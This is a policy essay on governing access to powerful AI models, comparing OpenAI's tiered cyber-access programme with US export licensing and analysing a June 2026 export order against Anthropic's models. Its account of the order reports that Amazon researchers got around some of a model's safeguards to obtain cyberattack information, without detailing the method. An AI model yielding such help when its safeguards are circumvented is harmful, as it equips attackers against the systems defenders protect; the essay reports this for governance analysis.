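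An identity check also can't establish what a verified user will do. A criminal with no record can pass, and a foreign intelligence service can register a genuine company. The check still has some value, because people who have handed over a passport risk prosecution and can't easily return under another name after a ban. That deterrent works only if OpenAI notices the misuse and a court can reach the user, so it is much weaker against a government's hackers than against a teenager.

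The case for giving access to only a small group is that one bad admission can do enormous damage. An attacker who finds a flaw in common software can use it against every machine that runs that software, and each new person with access adds to that risk. A developer can get to know 50 organisations and investigate odd behaviour more closely than it could with thousands of accounts. It can also choose the suppliers whose repairs protect the most people. However, everyone else has to wait for those suppliers, and outsiders can still gain access, as some did when they reached Mythos through a contractor.

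The better policy depends largely on whether a model helps attackers more than defenders. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, after a limited preview, it had a reasonable case for broad access because its tests had shown that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI warned, however, that defenders might lose this advantage as models improved. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classified the new GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Linux results for GPT-6 Cyber also suggest that the July argument no longer holds for the strongest models.

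OpenAI has matched access to risk more closely than its slogan about access for all defenders suggests. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but generally not on Astra, although OpenAI is working to change that. OpenAI has always limited its top tier to a few organisations it selects. In June, according to CyberMaterial, it limited an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber to about 30 Daybreak partners. It had already conceded in April that models trained to be more permissive need more restrictive deployment. Google has a similar arrangement, Fairwind, which according to Shao gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without its security restrictions.

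Using automatic checks for a wide lower tier and individual judgement for a narrow upper tier seems a sensible way to manage the danger. It also means OpenAI's criteria are vaguest for the most valuable access. If OpenAI can't avoid using judgement there, written reasons for its decisions matter more than they do for a rule about security keys.

### When the check goes wrong

On 19 August 2026, people on OpenAI's community forum began to report that they had lost their Daybreak Blue access without notice. One had used it for more than a month and another for one day. OpenAI replied in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify their identity again.

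Several users then wrote that the new check rejected them, and some said the system blocked further attempts after three failures. One said OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the original error but could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. These complaints may not be representative, since users who regained access had little reason to post, but they are consistent with OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI now acknowledges that the disruption was its error, apologises, and tells those affected to reapply under current requirements with no guarantee of approval.

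OpenAI says it corrected a fault in its verification process and then removed access from the affected accounts. The fault may have let some people through without a proper check. If so, it was reasonable to check them again, but the fault doesn't explain why a user who failed the second check couldn't learn the reason. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it, though OpenAI does offer an appeal form to people whose whole account it has deactivated.

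An automated check may apply the same rule to everyone, but applicants can't show that it made a mistake if they don't know which part they failed. This weakens the claim that objective criteria make refusals easier to contest. OpenAI has to keep some details from impostors, but a second reviewer who can reverse decisions could correct mistakes without revealing those details to the applicant.

### How OpenAI uses the data

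In late October OpenAI told Blue users with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions "to improve our models", even if they had chosen not to share it. Many security researchers were angry. Their sessions could contain new methods and flaws that nobody else knew about, and OpenAI sells security products that might compete with theirs.

Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users would still be able to opt out of training. He said the company would use the data to prevent abuse of its models, not to train them on defenders' work. The distinction is sensible because a developer can't detect misuse without looking at how people use its models. But users have to trust OpenAI to keep the two purposes separate, and an outside auditor could check whether it does without seeing every researcher's secrets.

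Customers that don't want OpenAI to store their data must arrange zero data retention separately, because Daybreak approval does not include it. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict this option for its more permissive models. API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention now generally have to set up a feature called Private Safety Processing, presumably so that some safety checks can continue. This requirement is stricter than Anthropic's exemption from retention.

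### OpenAI's answers to the seven questions

1. Who decides? OpenAI does, after Persona has checked the applicant's identity or business. It doesn't name the office responsible for the final decision, and the support staff who answer complaints have no power over the result. This is a small example of Bovens's problem of many hands.

2. Are the criteria public? The requirements for accounts are public and specific. The standards for suitability are broad, and OpenAI gives no separate list of evidence for Daybreak Red or GPT-6 Cyber.

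3. Is there a decision record? Successful companies receive a confirmation of which models and users OpenAI has approved. The published rules contain no commitment to record the reasons for a refusal. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but neither its announcements from February to August nor its current help pages give figures for refusals or withdrawals. Without them, nobody outside can tell whether the checks reject one applicant in a hundred or half of them.

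4. Is there a use log? OpenAI monitors use and ordinarily keeps data, since zero data retention needs a separate arrangement. Its Daybreak rules do not set a retention period or describe who can read the sessions, so Anthropic's account of its own log is considerably more informative.

5. Can a refused party appeal? Some applicants can try the check again or reapply, but the rules offer no independent review. A user who believes the check itself is faulty has to go back through the same check.

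6. When does access end? Approval has no general expiry date. Individuals can lose it if they stop paying for a plan or no longer have a qualifying security key, and they may have to apply again after fixing the problem. OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber is a useful safeguard, because a company that qualified for an older model does not automatically receive the stronger one. There is no date for ending the restrictions on Astra.

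7. Who outside checks the decider, and with what sanctions? The published rules give no outside body that role. Public complaints have had some effect, since OpenAI answered the forum users in August and clarified its data policy after the anger in October. But it chose when to respond and how much to explain, and the users whom it still considered ineligible had nowhere else to go.

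## How export licences are granted, recorded and reviewed

The US government has licensed exports of sensitive goods for decades, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their access rules within months. When the government refuses a licence, it normally gives the company written reasons, the name of an official to call and a right of appeal. Most of the system concerns dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the legal authority, and the Export Administration Regulations set out the detailed rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. The government used these powers on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

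### One application, from filing to expiry

Suppose a factory in Vietnam orders a precision milling machine from an American manufacturer, and the machine could cut parts for cars or missiles. The manufacturer first classifies the machine by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on the destination and the reason for control listed in the entry. A manufacturer that is unsure can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has 14 days to answer under its licensing rules, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*.

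If the sale needs a licence, the manufacturer files an application that describes the machine, its intended use and everyone involved in the deal. BIS considers how reliable those parties are and reviews any intelligence about them. It can also ask for a pre-licence check to confirm that the buyer is what it claims to be. If the factory or the Vietnamese government blocks the check, BIS takes that into account.

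BIS has nine days after registering the application to approve it, return it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or send it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy can review any application, though each may tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain kinds. They have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that opposes the sale must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it misses the deadline or leaves out the reasons, BIS treats it as having no objection.

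Only a department that objects to the sale has to explain its position. This protects exporters from vague objections, but it means that the file on a refusal will probably contain more argument than the file on an approval. Anyone who later asks why a dangerous buyer got a licence may find little explanation in the file.

President Clinton's Executive Order 12981 of December 1995 set up a process for escalating disputes between the departments to higher levels. In a message printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, he said its basic principles were that the other departments could review any application and that every application had to be resolved or reach him within 90 days. The current regulations keep both principles.

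| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS | 9 days | 9 |
| Review by other departments | Each makes a recommendation | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
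| President | The president | 5 days to appeal | 90 |

The chair of the first committee listens to the departments and then decides alone. The U.S. Code allows a majority vote there for a few subjects, including jet engine technology and "emerging or foundational technology". The manufacturer can present information in person at an open session, but only a department can appeal the decision. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the later ones. These signature requirements keep trivial disputes away from the president. They also mean that a career expert who thinks a sale is dangerous needs a political appointee willing to appeal.

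The 90-day process can take much longer than 90 calendar days because BIS doesn't count time spent waiting for information from the applicant, consulting certain foreign governments or carrying out a pre-licence check that officials requested and reported promptly. The U.S. Code only states Congress's view that licensing should be consistent with Clinton's order, so a later president could probably change the procedure without new legislation.

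BIS must write to the manufacturer within five days of deciding to refuse a licence. The letter gives the legal basis, any changes that might get the application approved and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the specific considerations behind the decision. It also names an official who can discuss the case. The manufacturer has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day, and the manufacturer then has another 45 days to appeal.

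A licence normally lasts four years. It covers only the items, use and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and value, and BIS can attach conditions. The manufacturer must pass these on to the buyer in writing. It must also keep its licences, even expired and unused ones, along with supporting documents and shipping records. After delivery, officials can inspect the machine to check that it is where it should be and is being used as the buyer promised. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. BIS can also suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and can order the return of a shipment at sea.

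### Exports within the country and letters to one company

If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A chip design company may therefore need a licence before it shows certain plans to an engineer on a work visa, although permanent residents and refugees are exempt. Because this rule controls access to knowledge, it is a closer parallel to controlling access to an AI model than a rule on selling milling machines is.

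Deemed exports raise the same problem with staff and contractors that Anthropic had with Mythos Preview. BIS treats a licence to share technology with an organisation as also covering the foreign staff at its authorised sites, if they are permanent and regular employees. Someone who comes in for a week to repair the servers isn't automatically covered. BIS can also add a condition that excludes particular nationalities.

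BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a particular product, buyer or destination even if the general rules do not. The company has to comply before it can dispute the requirement. These letters let BIS stop a worrying shipment quickly, without first writing a rule for a whole industry. But BIS does not ordinarily publish them, so a competitor with a similar product may not know that one exists.

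### Who checks the licensor

Congress can see more of BIS's decisions than anyone else outside the executive branch. Under the U.S. Code, BIS must hand over licensing information if the chair or the most senior minority member of a responsible committee requests it. The minority member's right to ask is valuable because it lets the minority party see the information without the majority's agreement. The president must also explain proposed changes to the export regulations to a House committee and a Senate committee before making them.

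The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which became law on 19 August 2025, also requires the commerce secretary to report to the two committees each year, funding permitting, on some of the riskiest sales. It covers buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo if they are on either of two BIS lists of restricted organisations. Each report must list who applied to sell to these buyers, the item, its estimated value, whether BIS approved the sale, and the date, place and result of end-use checks. The first report was due by 19 August 2026.

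The report gives the committees a limited record of decisions, covering refusals as well as grants. The law does not require BIS to report its reasons or the recommendations of the other departments. The report also leaves out buyers that are on neither BIS list, even if they are on the Pentagon's separate list of alleged Chinese military companies.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can examine licensing more closely. In 2001, GAO found that the Commerce Department had sent 83% of its licence applications to other agencies for review in the previous fiscal year. Those cases took 54 days on average, compared with 28 for the rest. These figures are old, and processing times are weak evidence of whether officials approved the right buyers. The Commerce Department's inspector general can also audit BIS. Both offices can embarrass BIS with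 a critical report, but neither can reverse a licence.

An exporter that is refused a licence can appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. An appeal may correct a junior official's mistake, but it is unlikely to help if the under secretary set the policy that led to the refusal. Rival companies and American customers who fear that exports will cause a shortage have no comparable way to contest someone else's licence.

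Two rules weaken these checks. The first requires BIS to keep licence applications and its decisions on them confidential unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. A congressional committee can publish this material only if the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest, and GAO's staff can pass it only to Congress. Some secrecy is justified because an application can reveal a company's customers and prices to its competitors. But confidentiality also prevents newspapers and researchers from comparing the buyers BIS approved with those it refused.

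The second is an exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. That law usually requires an agency to let the public comment on a proposed rule, and allows a court to overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks a reasoned basis. Congress exempted most export-control work from both provisions, except in certain penalty cases. A company can still try to argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but that is much harder to prove than that an official ignored the evidence.

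Defenders of the exemption usually argue that judges are poorly placed to weigh secret intelligence or foreign policy, and that blocking a dangerous sale can't wait for a trial. The second argument hardly applies to an approval that officials have already considered for months.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, which stopped sales. It reversed its position three months later, as Becher recounted in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China.

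In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the sales going to the US government. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would judge applications for such exports case by case, rather than presuming, in effect, that it would refuse them.

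Under the new policy, applicants had to show that exports would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers bought. Buyers had to have "sufficient security procedures" (quoted in BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*) and could not use the chips for military purposes.

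The day after the policy changed, Trump signed a 25% tariff on advanced chips such as the H200. According to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026), the tariff was aimed at chips passing through the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so the testing requirement would bring those chips into the United States, where the tariff would apply.

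This roundabout method may have been a response to legal doubts. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for licences. The Congressional Research Service said both provisions might prevent the government from taking a share of licensed chip sales. A tariff is formally a tax on imports. Even if that makes the payment lawful, the government still earns money only when it approves a sale. Nvidia has the clearest ground to sue over the payment but little reason to challenge the arrangement that lets it sell.

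The administration made two main arguments for the sales. It said that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). It also argued that Chinese companies such as Huawei would put less effort into catching up if their customers could buy American chips. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called the second argument a "fantasy". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance in technology. An industry analyst later said that sales had been limited because Beijing had not authorised imports. If so, American licences probably did little to weaken Beijing's support for Chinese chipmakers.

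Other critics objected to how the government made the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials were concerned that the government was trading national security decisions for revenue or concessions. They said this could be seen as contradicting its past practice of rejecting Chinese efforts to negotiate on such terms. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, wrote to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, to demand the reasons for the H200 decision. Their letter, which Fox News reported, complained of "the President directing you to approve licenses". Three people with knowledge of the matter later told The Information that Kessler had pressured staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

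That kind of pressure would undermine the interagency appeals process without breaking any of its rules. The other departments can still object, but their appointees work for the same president, who has already announced the result and would also hear the final appeal.

In July 2026 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports of the H200 to China had been minimal so far. He also said the Commerce Department had given Congress a list of applications and their status, which was kept confidential from the public, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

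This changed on 19 November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee described the release as the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the 2018 law. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026. Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

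All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this called into question whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Law report that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. In those cases BIS could not have relied on the listing, though it could have looked at the same evidence as the Pentagon.

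Nvidia replied that the process had taken more than six months and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, also thought the figures showed restraint, because BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. But that share depends on how many chips the companies chose to request, so the individual approvals are more informative. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved exactly 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and exactly 75,000 AMD chips each for four other buyers, two of them subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. These identical amounts look more like a standard ceiling than a separate judgement about each buyer.

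Other details in the records raise doubts about the review. The committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion (the chips ending up with someone else) as "low". Because the rating never varied, it couldn't help officials decide which buyers to inspect. Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that their offices were empty. Mast did not know whether BIS had approved sales involving them, but a pre-licence check should find an empty office.

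Any mistakes may have done little damage. The records, dated 11 May, list the approved transactions as "approved, not shipped". In November, Nvidia did report quarterly revenue of $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips in China, but by then it had stopped shipping the H200 there.

Congress's check on BIS worked, in that the public learned which buyers BIS had approved, and both BIS and Nvidia had to defend themselves. But it took six months from the date of the records, and it depended on a Republican chairman willing to embarrass a Republican administration. Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had a right to see the same information but could not have published it alone. In January the committee had approved a bill that would let Congress review advanced chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win*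 (2026) predicted that the plan would cause a rift with the administration.

### The seven questions for export licensing

1. Who decides? BIS does in most cases, and the regulations identify who is responsible at each stage of a dispute. Political direction can make this less clear. When BIS issued a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power abroad, it said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

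2. Are the criteria public? The control list, the licensing rules and the conditions for the H200 are public. Is-informed letters are the main exception. Some published standards also leave a lot to judgement, such as what counts as a sufficient security procedure.

3. Is there a decision record? There is, and it covers refusals as well as approvals, which is more than Anthropic or OpenAI has promised. Its main defect is that departments have to justify only their objections.

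4. Is there a use log? Exporters keep shipping records and officials can inspect goods after delivery, but nobody continuously records what the buyer does with them. A developer that offers its model through an API can see far more than BIS can.

5. Can a refused party appeal? Yes, with written reasons to argue against and a fixed deadline. However, the head of BIS hears the appeal, and a court usually can't examine whether the decision was reasonable.

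6. When does access end? The licence shows its expiry date, usually four years after issue, and a company that wants to continue must ask for an extension or a new licence. But expiry stops only further shipments. The buyer keeps the machine or the chip, just as someone with a copy of a model's weights can continue to run it. The controls themselves have no general end date, although conditions on old licences lapse if BIS stops requiring a licence for the item.

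7. Who outside checks the decider, and with what sanctions? Congressional committees and GAO can see the files. Congress can hold hearings, change the law or cut BIS's budget, and in unusual cases a committee can publish what it has found. No outside body regularly reviews individual approvals, and the annual report to Congress would not give it the reasons it needed to do so.

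## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about its two strongest models. The department had fairly regularly used such letters to stop American companies from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter instead covered every foreign national in the world. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone in response, and the public version stayed off for about 18 days.

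### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to its Glasswing partners. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

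On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned senior officials that Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and obtained information about cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) reported in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model or Amazon had done so on its own.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when he refused. Someone familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Both accounts could be largely true. Amodei knew about the complaint, because he argued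 in several calls with officials that the weakness was narrow, but he may not have known that a ban on foreign users would follow if he failed to persuade them.

The letter arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night.

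The shutdown also affected people using the models to improve security. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's staff then met officials almost every day. Lutnick sent two more letters, which relaxed the controls and then withdrew them.

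| Date | Addressed to | Effect | Power that Lutnick kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Anthropic needs a licence to give either model to any foreign person | The requirement lasts "until further notice" |
| 26 June | Tom Brown, chief compute officer | Mythos 5 can go to organisations listed in Annex A and their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's foreign staff | He can change the list "at any time" |
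| 30 June | Tom Brown | Anthropic no longer needs a licence for either model | The department can reimpose the controls |

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but some earlier users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer to regain access. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the end of the controls, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to readmit these partners, so the government still had influence over who got access after its order had ended.

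### Why the government acted

Lutnick's first letter gave a legal reason but few facts. Reuters reported that he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. A Bloomberg story, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), noted that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The reports are consistent because the risk he cited is the one the regulation requires for imposing restrictions. Anthropic could tell from the letter which legal power he was using, but not what it had to fix.

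Officials and unnamed sources offered several explanations outside the letter. Sacks blamed the weakness Amazon had found, which he said made a cyber weapon operable. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already exploited it, though Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

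These problems need different remedies. A better filter might stop a stranger from misusing Fable, but it would not address a partner's ties to Beijing or give an agency more time to repair its systems. Without an official reason, Anthropic could not be sure what would satisfy the government, and outsiders could not judge whether the eventual settlement had solved the problem.

Amazon's finding also does little to explain the ban on Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's filters gave them little new. Concern about a particular partner would explain the ban better, but in that case Lutnick could have required a licence for that partner alone.

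Anthropic denied that the weakness was serious. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have obtained the same way, although Anthropic said that nobody had found a general method of defeating Fable's safeguards.

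Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

That finding is awkward for the department. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of risk, not a phone call. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, so CAISI may have had good grounds for concern in June, but the government has not published an assessment showing this.

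### How Annex A worked

Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor reported that there were more than 100 of these partners, all US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. It did not report who proposed them or how officials chose them. An organisation missing from Annex A could not tell whether Anthropic had left it out or the department had removed it.

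In practice, the annex also determined which Americans could use Mythos 5. The original order restricted access for foreign persons, so an American company whose staff were all citizens did not legally need to be on any list. But Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones, and it restored the model only to organisations the government had approved.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick could change that list "at any time". He also kept the right to adjust the controls in general "should circumstances change", but the reported wording about the list did not include that condition. If a power company on the list had been using Mythos 5 to search its control software for flaws, it could have lost access halfway through without having misused the model. The government needs a way to remove a partner whose login a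 spy has stolen, but a power to remove anyone for any reason goes much further, and it gives every organisation on the list a motive to avoid annoying the secretary.

The last letter no longer required a list but added conditions for Anthropic. According to Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

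Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail. It promised designated government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power for government research. It also promised to investigate serious weaknesses quickly and report them to the government. Many of these are sensible things for a developer to do. But the law firm Spencer Fane pointed out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the specific terms behind the letter remain undisclosed. If Lutnick declared a breach, outsiders would have trouble checking whether one had occurred.

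### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach a military intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

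Both provisions apply only if the model is something export law controls. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any item that Fable or Mythos helps to make. The model's weights would most easily qualify as something the law controls. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that controlled some weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it a few months later.

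Even a valid control on weights would not reach most users, who never receive a copy of the weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggested that the model's answers might count as technology if they helped someone develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, objected that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

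The larger dispute is over whether export controls cover remote use. An engineer in Toronto who sends Fable a question receives an answer but no copy of the model. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled items. The bill suggests that many members thought the bureau lacked this power, but it doesn't settle the question, since Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

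The deemed export rule applies to foreign nationals inside the United States only when technology is "released" to them, so the department would have to show that access to Fable does this. BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone was not enough. The department's most promising reply is to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic would struggle to dismiss this risk because it has accused Chinese laboratories of doing the same thing.

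The Harvard essay responds by comparing the models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule exempts object code. By the same reasoning, the rule would exempt a model even if a user might laboriously extract some ability from it. The comparison seems persuasive for someone who asks a few dozen questions a day, but less so for an organisation that sends millions of requests to copy the model. The department could restrict that kind of use without excluding the engineer in Toronto.

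The order's worldwide scope is even harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation concerns particular countries and users, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The government could defend the scope as a way to stop a Chinese agent from gaining access by posing as a Canadian, but the agent could still pose as an American, since the order left Americans free to use the models.

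The legal case for control was therefore strongest for the small group of foreign Anthropic employees who worked directly with the weights. Lutnick's second letter exempted the company's foreign employees for Mythos 5 but left ordinary foreign users under control, though the legal case for controlling them was much weaker.

### The case for stopping access first

A government that waits for certainty about a dangerous model may act too late. It can restore access after a false alarm, but it can't take back an attack tool that a foreign intelligence service has already built with the model's help. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, considers this argument stronger than critics admit. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney similarly argues for suspending access first and settling the technical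 dispute afterwards.

The circumstances of the warning support this. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and offers its models to customers, so it had an interest in keeping Fable on sale. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If officials believed that strangers could use those abilities through Fable, they had reason to act within hours. An is-informed letter was one of their few tools that worked that quickly. Anthropic agreed in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

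How far this justifies the order depends partly on what other models could do. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it gives an adversary something new and controlling it because it has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's tests count heavily against the order under the first approach, since an attacker could have used an older model, but hardly matter under the second. The second is easier to administer because officials don't need to know what every competing model can do, but it would cover most advanced models. The department did not say which approach it was using.

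Urgency also becomes a weaker justification as time passes. Anthropic's engineers were at the Commerce Department by the Monday after the order. By then, officials could have given the company a written account of the weakness and a test for restoring access, without publishing anything useful to an attacker. They could also have considered narrower measures, such as restoring Mythos 5 to trusted partners while Anthropic repaired Fable, a step they took after two weeks. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argued that the government lacked both a standard process for evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies for them.

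The lack of a standard made it hard to rule out a political motive. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were less capable than Mythos, which would explain why only Anthropic received a letter. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, so it was not concerned only with Anthropic.

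Lutnick's later comments did not help separate the security question from the political one. In a September interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), he said the administration trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said. "They're back on the right side."

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, while one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, went to court. Legion, in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have excluded them even if Anthropic had been able to keep Fable running for Americans.

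Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the suspension was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

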